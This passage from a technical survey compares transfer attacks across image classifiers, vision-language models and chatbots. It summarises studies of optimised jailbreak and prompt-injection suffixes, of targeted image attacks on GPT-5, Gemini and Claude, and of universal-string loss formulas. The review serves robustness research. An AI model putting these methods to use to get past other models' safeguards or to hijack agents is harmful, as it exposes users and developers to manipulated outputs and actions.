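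Neither study shows how well an attack designed for a large L2 budget would transfer. Chen and colleagues kept the L-infinity limit throughout, and the L2 attacks in the cloud tests minimised the perturbation. The evidence shows that an L-infinity budget alone is not enough for a fair comparison, since an attack can improve its transfer by making more visible changes within the same budget. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

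### Why a chosen wrong answer is harder to transfer

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes. Suppose an attack makes the surrogate classify a cat as a toaster, but the victim classifies the same image as a tray. This counts as a success if the attack was untargeted, but not if its target was "toaster". A change that lowers the score for "cat" on both models may raise the score for "toaster" only on the surrogate.

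Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of 10, but most still transferred poorly. One attack, SU, produced the chosen class every time on ResNet-50 but only 3.4% of the time on the other twelve models and defences. Simple averaging over several surrogates fooled the four transformers 54% of the time without a target, but with one it produced the chosen class only 0.6% of the time.

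The best targeted results came from L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. On the seven undefended victim models, it produced the chosen class 78% of the time on average. It succeeded 86.8% of the time against one of the defences that clean the image, but less than 3% of the time against each of the other four defences. Although L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, its overall average was 53%, compared with 36% for Everywhere Attack, which the paper calls the state of the art for targeted attacks that transform the input.

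OPS was an exception to the pattern. It produced the chosen class 36% to 49% of the time against the four defences that stopped L2T, but averaged only 24% on the seven undefended victims. A method can therefore do well against defences without being the best against undefended models.

Mao and colleagues counted how often each commercial service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. On average, this happened for 10.0% of images at Google, 9.7% at Aliyun, 3.8% at Amazon and 2.9% at Baidu. The services return several labels, so some of these answers may also have included the correct one. Pretraining the surrogate raised the rate of matching wrong labels by 2 percentage points, although it lowered the overall error rate. The group suggests that a targeted attack depends more on knowing what the target class looks like than on the exact boundary of the correct class.

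### Why vision-language models look at different things

Many attacks on vision-language models use only a surrogate's vision encoder. To transfer, the perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change must carry through the rest of the model and alter the text it generates.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the most important 20% of image patches for LLaVA with those for CLIP-L, a popular vision encoder. The two sets overlapped about as much as random sets would. The number of patches in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.112, while two random choices of 20% would give about 0.111.

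Patches that CLIP linked to a caption of the image agreed better with LLaVA's, at 0.223. Hiding them also damaged LLaVA's descriptions more than hiding the same number of random patches. The group's attack therefore concentrates the perturbation on parts of the image that a caption mentions, and the group reports better transfer to open and commercial models.

The attack limits the average change allowed per pixel, not the largest change. With an average budget of 8/255, half spread evenly and half in proportion to relevance, a pixel three times as relevant as average could change by 16/255. Results at a given average budget are therefore not comparable with those of attacks that use the same number as an L-infinity limit.

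### Targeted attacks on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tried to make three commercial models describe one photograph as if it were another. Their attack, VISTA, used eight surrogate vision encoders, 300 momentum steps and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. For each encoder $f_i$ with weight $w_i$, the main part of the loss compares the altered image with the target photograph, $x_t$:

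$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i w_i\left[1-\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x_t)\big)\right]$$

The attack also selects where to change the image. It hides random patches, prompts a vision-language model to describe what remains, and measures how much the description changes. It then allows larger changes in the patches that affect the description most. One version prompts an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the victim model while building the image. The other queries the victim 121 times per image, so it is not a pure transfer attack.

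The researchers had the victim model describe both the altered image and the target photograph, then automatically scored how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a score of at least 0.3 as a success, which agreed with human judgement on 93.7% of 300 samples. A stricter test required the description of the altered image to mention or imply all three keywords chosen for the target. The table gives the results on 100 pairs of photographs, with the keyword test after the slash.

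| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-Attack | 96% / 24% | 81% / 14% | 9% / 1% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% / 30% | 84% / 13% | 20% / 3% |
| VISTA, asking Qwen3-VL | 93% / 19% | 81% / 16% | 64% / 10% |
| VISTA, asking the victim | 97% / 22% | 85% / 17% | 70% / 13% |

With only 100 pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance. On GPT-5 and Gemini, VISTA did about as well as the two earlier attacks, and on GPT-5 both earlier attacks did better on the keyword test. Its clear advantage was on Claude. Without the answers about hidden patches, the version that queries Claude fell from 70% to 19%, close to FOA-Attack's result.

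These rates are far higher than those of most targeted attacks on image classifiers, but those attacks must produce one exact class out of 1,000, whereas here the description only has to be similar enough to the target's. When success required all three keywords, no attack exceeded 30% on any of the models.

The results again show that larger perturbations don't necessarily transfer better. When VISTA queried Qwen3-VL, its root-mean-square change to the image was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half the maximum the budget allowed. An older attack, SSA-CWA, used 0.060, almost the whole budget, but succeeded between 4% and 7% of the time on the three models.

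Keeping a model's weights secret didn't guarantee better protection. The version of VISTA that queries Qwen3-VL had an average success rate of 69.4% on five open models, lower than on GPT-5 or Gemini. It also worked against models that reason at length before answering, succeeding 81% of the time on OpenAI's o3, 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking.

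## Do text attacks transfer between models?

An optimised string often works on other prompts given to the same model, and sometimes on closely related models. Tests on 2023 chatbots also found that strings transferred widely between models from different developers. But in a June 2026 test, strings built on a small open model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results differ partly because the studies used models of different ages, different prompts and different ways of counting success.

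### Why strings carry over less easily than pixels

Two language models may split the same text into different tokens, whereas two image classifiers can read the same pixels. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Qwen has one of about 152,000. Only 11% of Qwen's tokens also appear in Llama 2's vocabulary. The victim model may therefore process a different token sequence from the one the attacker optimised.

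Differences between tokenisers matter less than the limited overlap in their vocabularies would suggest. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compared six tokenisers and found that their vocabularies overlapped by 49% on average. But when a different tokeniser split the paper's adversarial strings, 81% to 84% of the tokens stayed the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokeniser, which split the strings almost identically to Qwen's. Strings built on Qwen alone worked on 71% of prompts with GPT-3.5 and only 10% with GPT-4, so tokenisation can't explain that gap. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against optimised strings, found that such strings transferred poorly even between a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy of it.

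Tokens are also discrete, so a text attacker can't make a change slightly stronger to allow for differences between models, as an image attacker can by using more of the perturbation budget.

The target text can also hinder transfer, because the attacker usually optimises for one exact wording, which may be a likely output for the surrogate but not for the victim. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) argues that the unneeded last words of a target are especially harmful to transfer. Suppose the target is "bananas are blue, as everyone knows", and the surrogate gives the first three words a probability of 0.5 and the rest a probability of 0.01. The last words then account for 4.6 of the total loss of 5.3. The search will therefore mostly try to make those last words more likely, although the attacker doesn't need them and the victim might never produce them.

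As with images, fitting an attack too closely to the surrogate can reduce transfer. When Zou and colleagues optimised a string on four open models as surrogates, its success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the surrogates did not rise again.

### One string for many prompts or models

A universal string is one that the attacker optimises to work on many prompts, on several models, or both. The attacker adds up the losses:

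$$\min_s\ \sum_j\sum_i L_j(x_i\oplus s,\;y_i)$$

Here $s$ is the string, $x_i\oplus s$ is prompt $i$ with $s$ attached, $y_i$ is the target output for that prompt, and $L_j$ is the loss on model $j$. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) gives a similar sum for a text classifier, where the attacker wants one phrase that makes it give a chosen label to any document.

Because each loss is a negative logarithm, the sum heavily penalises a string that fails completely on one prompt. A string that gives one target a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001 has a total loss of 7.0. A string that gives both a probability of 0.4 has a total loss of 1.8, so the attack selects it. Adding the probabilities instead would favour the first string, by 0.901 to 0.8.

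An attacker using several models can add their gradients only if the models share a tokeniser, because otherwise the gradients' entries refer to different tokens. If the tokenisers differ, the attacker can still add the losses, because each model can compute its loss on the same text.

Attacks often transfer between prompts on one model. *FlipJev* (2026) tested a model whose classification task is set by a question in its input. On average, a string optimised for one of nine datasets changed the answer for 18% of documents from the other datasets, although each dataset used a different question. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) took strings that were each optimised for a single request and attached them to unrelated requests. On the open model Mistral-7B, these worked 51% of the time.

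Biswas and colleagues optimised one universal string for each set of 50 requests that chatbots should refuse. On Vicuna, these strings succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for strings made for individual requests. On the four other models, the universal strings did worse than the individual ones. On Falcon, for example, they succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% for individual strings.

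### The claims of 2023 and the first re-test

Zou and colleagues optimised their strings on two sizes of Vicuna and, in some runs, also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They used 25 requests that chatbots should refuse, then tested the strings on 388 others. In the last column of the table, an attack counts as a success if any of four strings worked, one of which was the other three joined.

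| Victim model | No attack | Best short string | Any of four strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Claude 2 is an exception in the table, although these results led many people to believe that such strings work on almost any chatbot. The success rates for PaLM 2 were measured leniently, since the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. They suggested that transfer to the GPT models was high because Vicuna's training data included answers from ChatGPT.

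Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on 13 open models and found no consistent transfer. On average, strings built on the same groups of models had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Strings built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

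Their stricter test used a more varied set of requests, judged answers with a safety classifier instead of looking for stock refusal phrases, and subtracted the rate at which requests succeeded without a string. They also included models whose safety training used human or automated preferences between answers. These models resisted the strings far better than models that had learned only from examples of good answers.

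Some of the strings give little evidence about transfer, however, because they were weak even on the models they were built on. Those built on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points.

### Strings built on Qwen3-4B

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, avoided this problem by testing transfer only in cases where the attack had worked on the surrogate at least some of the time. They attacked agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. In each test, the user asked for something ordinary, and the agent came across text in which the attacker had planted an instruction. A program then inspected the simulated environment, such as the mailbox or account, and counted the attack as successful only if the agent had carried out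 the attacker's action.

The researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the open model Qwen3-4B to optimise 30 tokens around each instruction. They then tried the resulting attacks, unchanged, on seven other models. The test covered 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, with four optimisation runs for each combination and six attempts per run.

| Model | String for one task | Universal string |
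| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The universal strings did worse than the others on the surrogate but better on every larger Qwen model. A string that has to work across many tasks probably relies less on the surrogate's response to one particular text.

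The rates within the Qwen family may overstate the effect of the optimised tokens. A plain instruction without them worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in one test environment and 20% in another, though almost never in the other two. The choice of cases also raised the rates, since the strings worked on Qwen3-4B only 23% to 24% of the time over all 80 combinations in the main experiment.

The low rates on GPT-5 also partly reflect how hard it was to attack by any method. Even a search that queried GPT-5 directly and rewrote the instruction in ordinary language succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts.

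### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied why some strings transfer and others don't. They optimised 10,000 strings on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests, then tried them on the other requests. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements agreed with people's in 98.65% of the cases checked.

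The study relies on a "refusal direction" inside each model. To find it, researchers average the model's activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. If $v$ is this direction, $a$ the activations for a request and $a_s$ the activations after adding string $s$, the string's push away from refusal is

$$\text{push}=a\cdot v-a_s\cdot v$$

If the refusal direction is $v=(1,0)$, a string that changes the activations from (3, 1) to (1, 2) has a push of 2 and also shifts them by 1 at right angles to $v$.

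Push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. On three of the models, strings worked less often on requests whose activations already pointed strongly towards refusal. The shift at right angles had smaller effects, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

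A string that stops a model from refusing will naturally move it away from its refusal direction, so push is close to a description of success. To test whether push causes success, Ball and colleagues also changed the optimisation to reward push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, which suggests a small causal effect.

Strings built on Llama 3.2, the more strongly aligned model, worked on Qwen-2.5 more often than strings built on Qwen-2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. Building strings against a more resistant model may make them more effective. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with strings made for other requests, so it may just be easier to attack in general. A comparison of only two models can't distinguish between these explanations.

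How similarly two models represent harmful requests predicts transfer only within model families. Wertheizer and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.91 between this similarity and transfer within families, but −0.34 across families. They still attribute transfer in general to shared internal structure, partly because a defence that made Mistral's representations less like another model's cut transfer from 36% to about 1%. That drop isn't strong evidence for their explanation, because a version of the defence without the component that reduces similarity cut transfer to zero, though it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

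### Why other studies found higher rates

The table compares some of the results on OpenAI's models.

| Study | Surrogate | Victim | What counts as success | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-4 | Any of four strings gets a compliant answer | 46.9% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Llama 2 or Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Two judge models both call the answer harmful | 20–21% |
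| Nurlanov and colleagues | Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | GPT-4 Turbo | A judge model calls the answer harmful, with up to 20 strings per request | 22.0% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | The agent carries out the attacker's action | under 2% |

Model age is one likely reason for the differences. Nurlanov and colleagues reached 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. Biswas and colleagues reported limited success on the newer GPT-4o-mini and on several Claude models. Developers may have improved the models' training, but they can also add filters or block known strings, as Meade and colleagues point out. Someone testing a model from outside can't tell which of these changes made the attacks less successful.

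Nurlanov and colleagues tried up to 20 strings per request, so the success rate for a single string on GPT-4 Turbo could be far below 22%. They also report the result from the best group of surrogates for each victim, and the group that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo.

The choice of requests can change the result even on the same victim model. In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, attack strings from other models worked on Mistral 36% of the time with one set of requests and 11.8% with another, though the second test also used fewer surrogates. The attack goals also differ, since a chatbot can comply with a request in many wordings, whereas Hofer's agents had to make the right tool calls with the right details.

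Some of the higher reported transfer rates are unreliable. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) reports that attack strings built on Llama 2 worked 9% of the time on Llama 2 itself, 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. But another table in the same paper gives 0.5% for GPT-3.5.

### How far the comparison with images goes

The high transfer rates for images in the previous section mostly come from untargeted attacks on classifiers. Attacks on language models are usually meant to produce a particular kind of answer or action, so targeted image attacks are a closer, though inexact, comparison.

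Some image attacks transfer as badly as the strings built on Qwen3-4B. *MissClick* (2026) altered screenshots to mislead two models that choose where to click. Images built on one model fooled the other 14% to 55% of the time when any wrong click counted, but 2% to 9% when the click had to land where the attacker chose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) altered harmless images so that safety filters would flag them. The attack succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on the filter it was built on, and at most 3.7% of the time on the others. No study here ran a text attack and an image attack with the same goal, surrogate and victim, so it's unclear whether text attacks generally transfer worse than image attacks.

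## How do the settings compare on the same task?

On the same classifiers and images, white-box attacks usually need the smallest perturbations, but a score-based attack can match a simple white-box one if it can make thousands of queries. Transfer attacks need larger perturbations. For an attacker without the weights, the choice between querying the victim model and using a surrogate depends on the victim and on how many queries are possible. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about this choice.

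### Four kinds of access on the same networks

The broadest early comparison is the 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, who ran 15 attacks on 16 networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They tested all four kinds of access, using targeted and untargeted attacks, under L2 and L-infinity. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and against the number of steps or queries.

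The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD-AT and TRADES are forms of adversarial training. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. NES estimates gradients from queries, while NATTACK searches for a normal distribution of perturbations whose samples are likely to fool the network.

| Access | Undefended ResNet-56 | PGD-AT | TRADES | RSE |
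| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 92.6% | 87.3% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| White-box (20 sign steps) | 0.0% | 48.3% | 56.8% | 23.5% |
| Transfer (10 sign steps on a surrogate) | 70.3% | 70.2% | 72.2% | 60.0% |
| Score-based, NES (up to 20,000 queries) | 0.0% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 79.7% |
| Score-based, NATTACK (up to 20,000 queries) | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The decision-based attacks have no row because they work only under L2, and Dong and colleagues published those results only as curves.

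Access to the model mattered most on the undefended network. The median perturbation needed to fool it was 0.002 for the white-box attack and 0.049 for the transfer attack, roughly 25 times as large. On PGD-AT the medians were 0.030 and 0.055. Part of the difference between the two networks may come from the surrogate, which was TRADES for every victim except TRADES itself. TRADES is adversarially trained, so it resembles PGD-AT more than it resembles an undefended ResNet.

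NATTACK left accuracy as low as the white-box attack did, or lower, on six of the eight CIFAR-10 networks. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so this result shows that 20 sign steps were not the best use of white-box access, rather than that the weights are useless. The sign steps took 20 forward and 20 backward passes, while NATTACK took up to 20,000 forward passes.

Whether the transfer or the score-based attack was stronger depended on the network attacked. NES, the score-based attack, reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, while the transfer attack reduced it only to 70.3%. The transfer attack was stronger against RSE, a defence whose random noise disrupts NES's gradient estimates. It reduced accuracy to 60.0%, compared with 79.7% for NES.

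### Which orderings held under both norms

For the fixed-budget curves on CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues used 8/255 under L-infinity and 1.0 under L2. The L2 budget allows perturbations only 57% as long, measured in L2, as the L-infinity budget does, so the accuracies under the two norms aren't comparable. The order of the defences is more informative, with adversarially trained networks the most robust under both norms, although their developers had trained them only for L-infinity. Randomised defences resisted score-based attacks under L-infinity and decision-based attacks under L2, on both datasets.

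The order of PGD-AT and TRADES was less stable. Under white-box L-infinity attacks, TRADES was more accurate at budgets of 8/255 and 0.05, but PGD-AT was more accurate at 0.15, so testing at only one budget would miss the reversal. This reversal matters little to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because people would easily see a change of 0.15 (about 38/255).

The transfer attacks ranked differently on the two datasets. Momentum and random resizing helped on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this to larger images making it easier to overfit the surrogate, but they also switched from an adversarially trained surrogate to an undefended ResNet-152, so image size may not be the reason.

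### Transfer and visibility measured together

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well 23 attacks transfer and how visible their changes are. They altered 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They assessed visibility with five computed measures, including SSIM, LPIPS and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), and used no human judges. FID compares two sets of images using features extracted by the Inception-v3 classifier, with higher values meaning bigger differences.

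The table shows plain PGD and some of the transfer attacks. The success rate is the average over four undefended victim models. The typical change is the root-mean-square pixel change, calculated from the published PSNR, in levels out of 255.

| Attack | Success | Typical change | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 54.3% | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 34 |
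| Momentum | 62.8% | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 48 |
| DIM (resizing and padding) | 76.2% | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66 |
| RFA, surrogate trained under L2 | 87.0% | 11.2 | 0.720 | 0.185 | 70 |
| RFA, surrogate trained under L-infinity | 71.4% | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60 |
| CDA (a network generates the perturbation) | 94.6% | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

Every transfer attack scored worse than PGD on four of the five measures. On the fifth, SSIM, only the two versions of RFA scored better than PGD, because their perturbations follow the shapes in the picture. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all existing transfer attacks sacrifice imperceptibility.

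Some attacks transfer better while being only slightly more visible. DIM's LPIPS was 0.176 against PGD's 0.175, yet it fooled the victims 22 percentage points more often. More visible attacks didn't always transfer better. Momentum was more visible than DIM on every measure except FID, but transferred less well. AA was more visible than PGD on all five measures and succeeded only 48.9% of the time.

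FID is a doubtful measure of visibility here. It relies on a classifier's features, and a transferable attack is likely to disturb those features whether or not people see anything. DIM and PGD were almost equal on the other measures, but DIM's FID was twice as high. DIM also fooled Inception-v3 more often (69.8% against 43.6%). Even PGD's changes are probably visible at this budget, judging by the human tests that Laidlaw's group ran at half that budget.

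The attacks in the table used different amounts of computation. Zhao's group gave the momentum attack 10 steps, because more steps didn't help it, and gave DIM 50 steps with five altered copies of the image per step, or 250 gradients in all. They used the same number of copies for all five attacks that transform the input. With equal copies, DIM, the oldest of the five, did best, and Admix, the newest, transferred poorly. Earlier comparisons gave Admix several copies per step and DIM only one.

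### Surrogates or queries?

Qian (2026) found in *Visual Inception* that surrogate-based attacks outperformed query-based attacks. The victim was a simulated shopping assistant that stores users' photographs and retrieves them when it recommends products. The attacker alters a photograph so that the assistant retrieves it for certain requests and recommends what the attacker wants.

| Attack | Queries | Success | Time |
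| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer from several surrogates | 0 | 71.3% | 2.1 minutes |
| Score-based (NES) | 1,000 | 58.3% | 45.2 minutes |
| Score-based (NES) | 5,000 | 64.7% | 218.5 minutes |
| Decision-based (Boundary Attack) | 1,000 | 42.1% | 52.3 minutes |
| Decision-based (Boundary Attack) | 10,000 | 51.8% | 485.7 minutes |

Qian concludes that an attacker should invest in diverse surrogates. The test supports this only weakly, because the paper doesn't state a common perturbation budget for it. In a separate experiment on the same assistant, raising the L-infinity budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased success from 61.2% to 82.3%. That 21.1-point increase is larger than the 13-point gap between the transfer attack and the 1,000-query attack.

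One of the three image encoders that the paper lists as surrogates, CLIP-ViT-L/14, is also the assistant's default encoder. If the attacker optimised against that encoder, the 71.3% is partly a white-box result. Transfer would probably still have worked without that encoder, since attacks built on one encoder succeeded against the other two 68.8% of the time on average.

NES was a weak choice of query attack. In the ImageNet tests described earlier, it needed about 19 times as many queries as Square Attack. Its success rate was also still rising at 5,000 queries. If every fivefold increase in queries added another 6.4 points, NES would match the transfer attack at about 26,000 queries, or 19 hours per run.

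Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in small steps. Their attack turns a photograph partway into noise, then removes the noise. At six points along the way, it queries the model under attack and adjusts the diffusion model's internal representation of the image to make a wrong answer more likely.

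They adapted six score-based attacks to work this way and compared them with eight transfer attacks, using 1,000 photographs and 11 victim models. The models classified 89.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The table shows two of the transfer attacks and the strongest score-based attack, with times for ResNet-50 on one graphics card.

| Attack | Query limit | Accuracy left | LPIPS | FID | Seconds per image |
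| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffAttack (transfer) | 0 | 39.4% | 0.143 | 65.4 | 18.3 |
| APA-GC (transfer) | 0 | 17.7% | 0.220 | 72.0 | 82.9 |
| ZO-signSGD (score-based) | 360 | 21.3% | 0.108 | 59.4 | 10.3 |
| ZO-signSGD (score-based) | 720 | 12.1% | 0.107 | 59.6 | 12.2 |

These attacks had no common budget either. The score-based attacks limited the change to the diffusion model's representation, not to the pixels. Their PSNR values correspond to a typical pixel change of about 17 levels out of 255 for ZO-signSGD and 22 for APA-GC, both more than an L-infinity budget of 16/255 allows. Much of this change probably comes from passing the photograph through the diffusion model, since even the weakest score-based attack, which left accuracy at 79.6%, changed pixels by about 15 levels.

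The unequal perturbation sizes don't explain why the score-based attack won at 720 queries, because it made the smaller changes. The choice of surrogates is a more serious problem. Each transferred image came from a single surrogate, and Chen and colleagues averaged the results over all the surrogates, good and bad. Qian's attacker used several surrogates at once, which usually improves transfer a great deal. Each study's setup therefore favoured the attack that won.

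The diffusion study also included a decision-based attack, which appeared less effective with more queries: ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. Like other decision-based attacks, it uses queries to move its images closer to the originals. The images end up so near the boundary between classes that rounding the pixel values to save an ordinary image file often restores the correct label. The extra queries did bring the images closer to the originals, improving FID from 67.5 to 60.9, but final accuracy doesn't measure this.

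### One ranking at four query limits

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of queries on two of the attacked models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B, so the same ranking can be compared at different query limits. On these two networks, average accuracy was 16.9% under APA-GC, 27.5% under a variant called APA-SG, and 41.6% under DiffAttack.

| Query limit per image | Accuracy left by ZO-signSGD | Transfer attacks it beats |
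| --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 53.9% | None of the three |
| 360 | 22.4% | APA-SG and DiffAttack |
| 720 | 11.7% | All three |
| 1,440 | 7.4% | All three |

With the same code, photographs and victims, a paper that stopped at 180 queries could have reported that transfer works better. The number of queries at which the ranking changes also depends on the version of the attack and on the victim. When the group steered the diffusion model towards the most likely wrong class, accuracy over all 11 victims fell to 14.6% with 365 queries, already below APA-GC's 17.7%. On four networks with adversarial training, even the plain version was slightly ahead at 360 queries, leaving accuracy at 15.5% against APA-GC's 16.5%.

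### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should compare attacks under the same norm and limit and report the actual size of the perturbations. In the 2022 tests, the typical change ranged from 10 to almost 16 levels under the same limit of 16/255. For attacks without a pixel limit, such as those that use diffusion models, the closest substitute is to compare success at equal visibility, preferably as judged by people.

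Testing at one perturbation budget is rarely enough to compare attacks. *BlackboxBench*, by Zheng and colleagues, found that some transfer attacks that make more meaningful changes to the image, including DRA, generally need larger budgets to stay strong. DRA did very well at 16/255 in the February 2026 benchmark, but it would probably rank lower at 4/255. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also argues that tests at a single budget can be misleading about a model's robustness.

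Cost is harder to equalise, because transfer attacks use computation and query attacks use the victim's answers. AttackBench could count forward and backward passes, since all its attacks had white-box access. Across access settings, the attacker needs a price for each query. If an image takes $t$ seconds of computation and $q$ queries, and each query costs the attacker as much as $c$ seconds of computation, then

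$$\text{cost}=t+c\,q$$

With the ResNet-50 times above, the total is 82.9 seconds for APA-GC and $12.2+720c$ for ZO-signSGD with its full 720 queries, where $c$ is the value of a query in seconds of computing time. The totals are equal at $c\approx0.098$. The score-based attack has the lower total if a query is worth less than about a tenth of a second, which is plausible for a model that the attacker can query freely. If queries cost money or risk a ban, the transfer attack has the lower total, although it also succeeds less often.

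The comparison depends on how many networks are attacked, because an attacker can try one transferred image on all of them but has to repeat a query attack for each. At the speed measured on ResNet-50, ten score-based attacks would take about 122 seconds and up to 7,200 queries, while building one APA-GC image takes 82.9 seconds and no queries.

Attacks must also be compared on the same victim model, because defences can change the success rate more than the choice of attack does. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet networks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% on an undefended network to 2.17% on one defended with a form of adversarial training from 2020. A transfer attack's success rate on undefended networks therefore doesn't show how it compares with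 a query attack on a defended one.

Comparisons also need care over the choice of surrogate, because Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between networks trained in the same way. For example, in the 2022 tests, a network with adversarial training had an error rate of 22.1% on images that PGD built on an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 22.2% without an attack. RFA, using a surrogate that also had adversarial training, raised the error rate to 62.0%. Djilani and colleagues report a smaller average gain of 6.49 percentage points from robust surrogates, at a quarter of the perturbation budget.

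Some studies try to remove differences in attack strength by dividing an attack's black-box success rate on the victim model by its white-box success rate on the surrogate. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of face recognition, averages this ratio over the victims. However, an attack with a higher ratio can fool the victim less often. An attack that fools the surrogate 40% of the time and the victim 36% has a ratio of 0.9, while one with rates of 100% and 60% has a ratio of 0.6.

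*StyleAT* includes a check that other comparisons could copy. One of its two attacks transferred worse, and the researchers tested whether this was because it ran for too many steps and overfitted the surrogate. They reran it with fewer steps and its ratio did not improve, so they could rule out the unequal number of steps as the cause of the gap.
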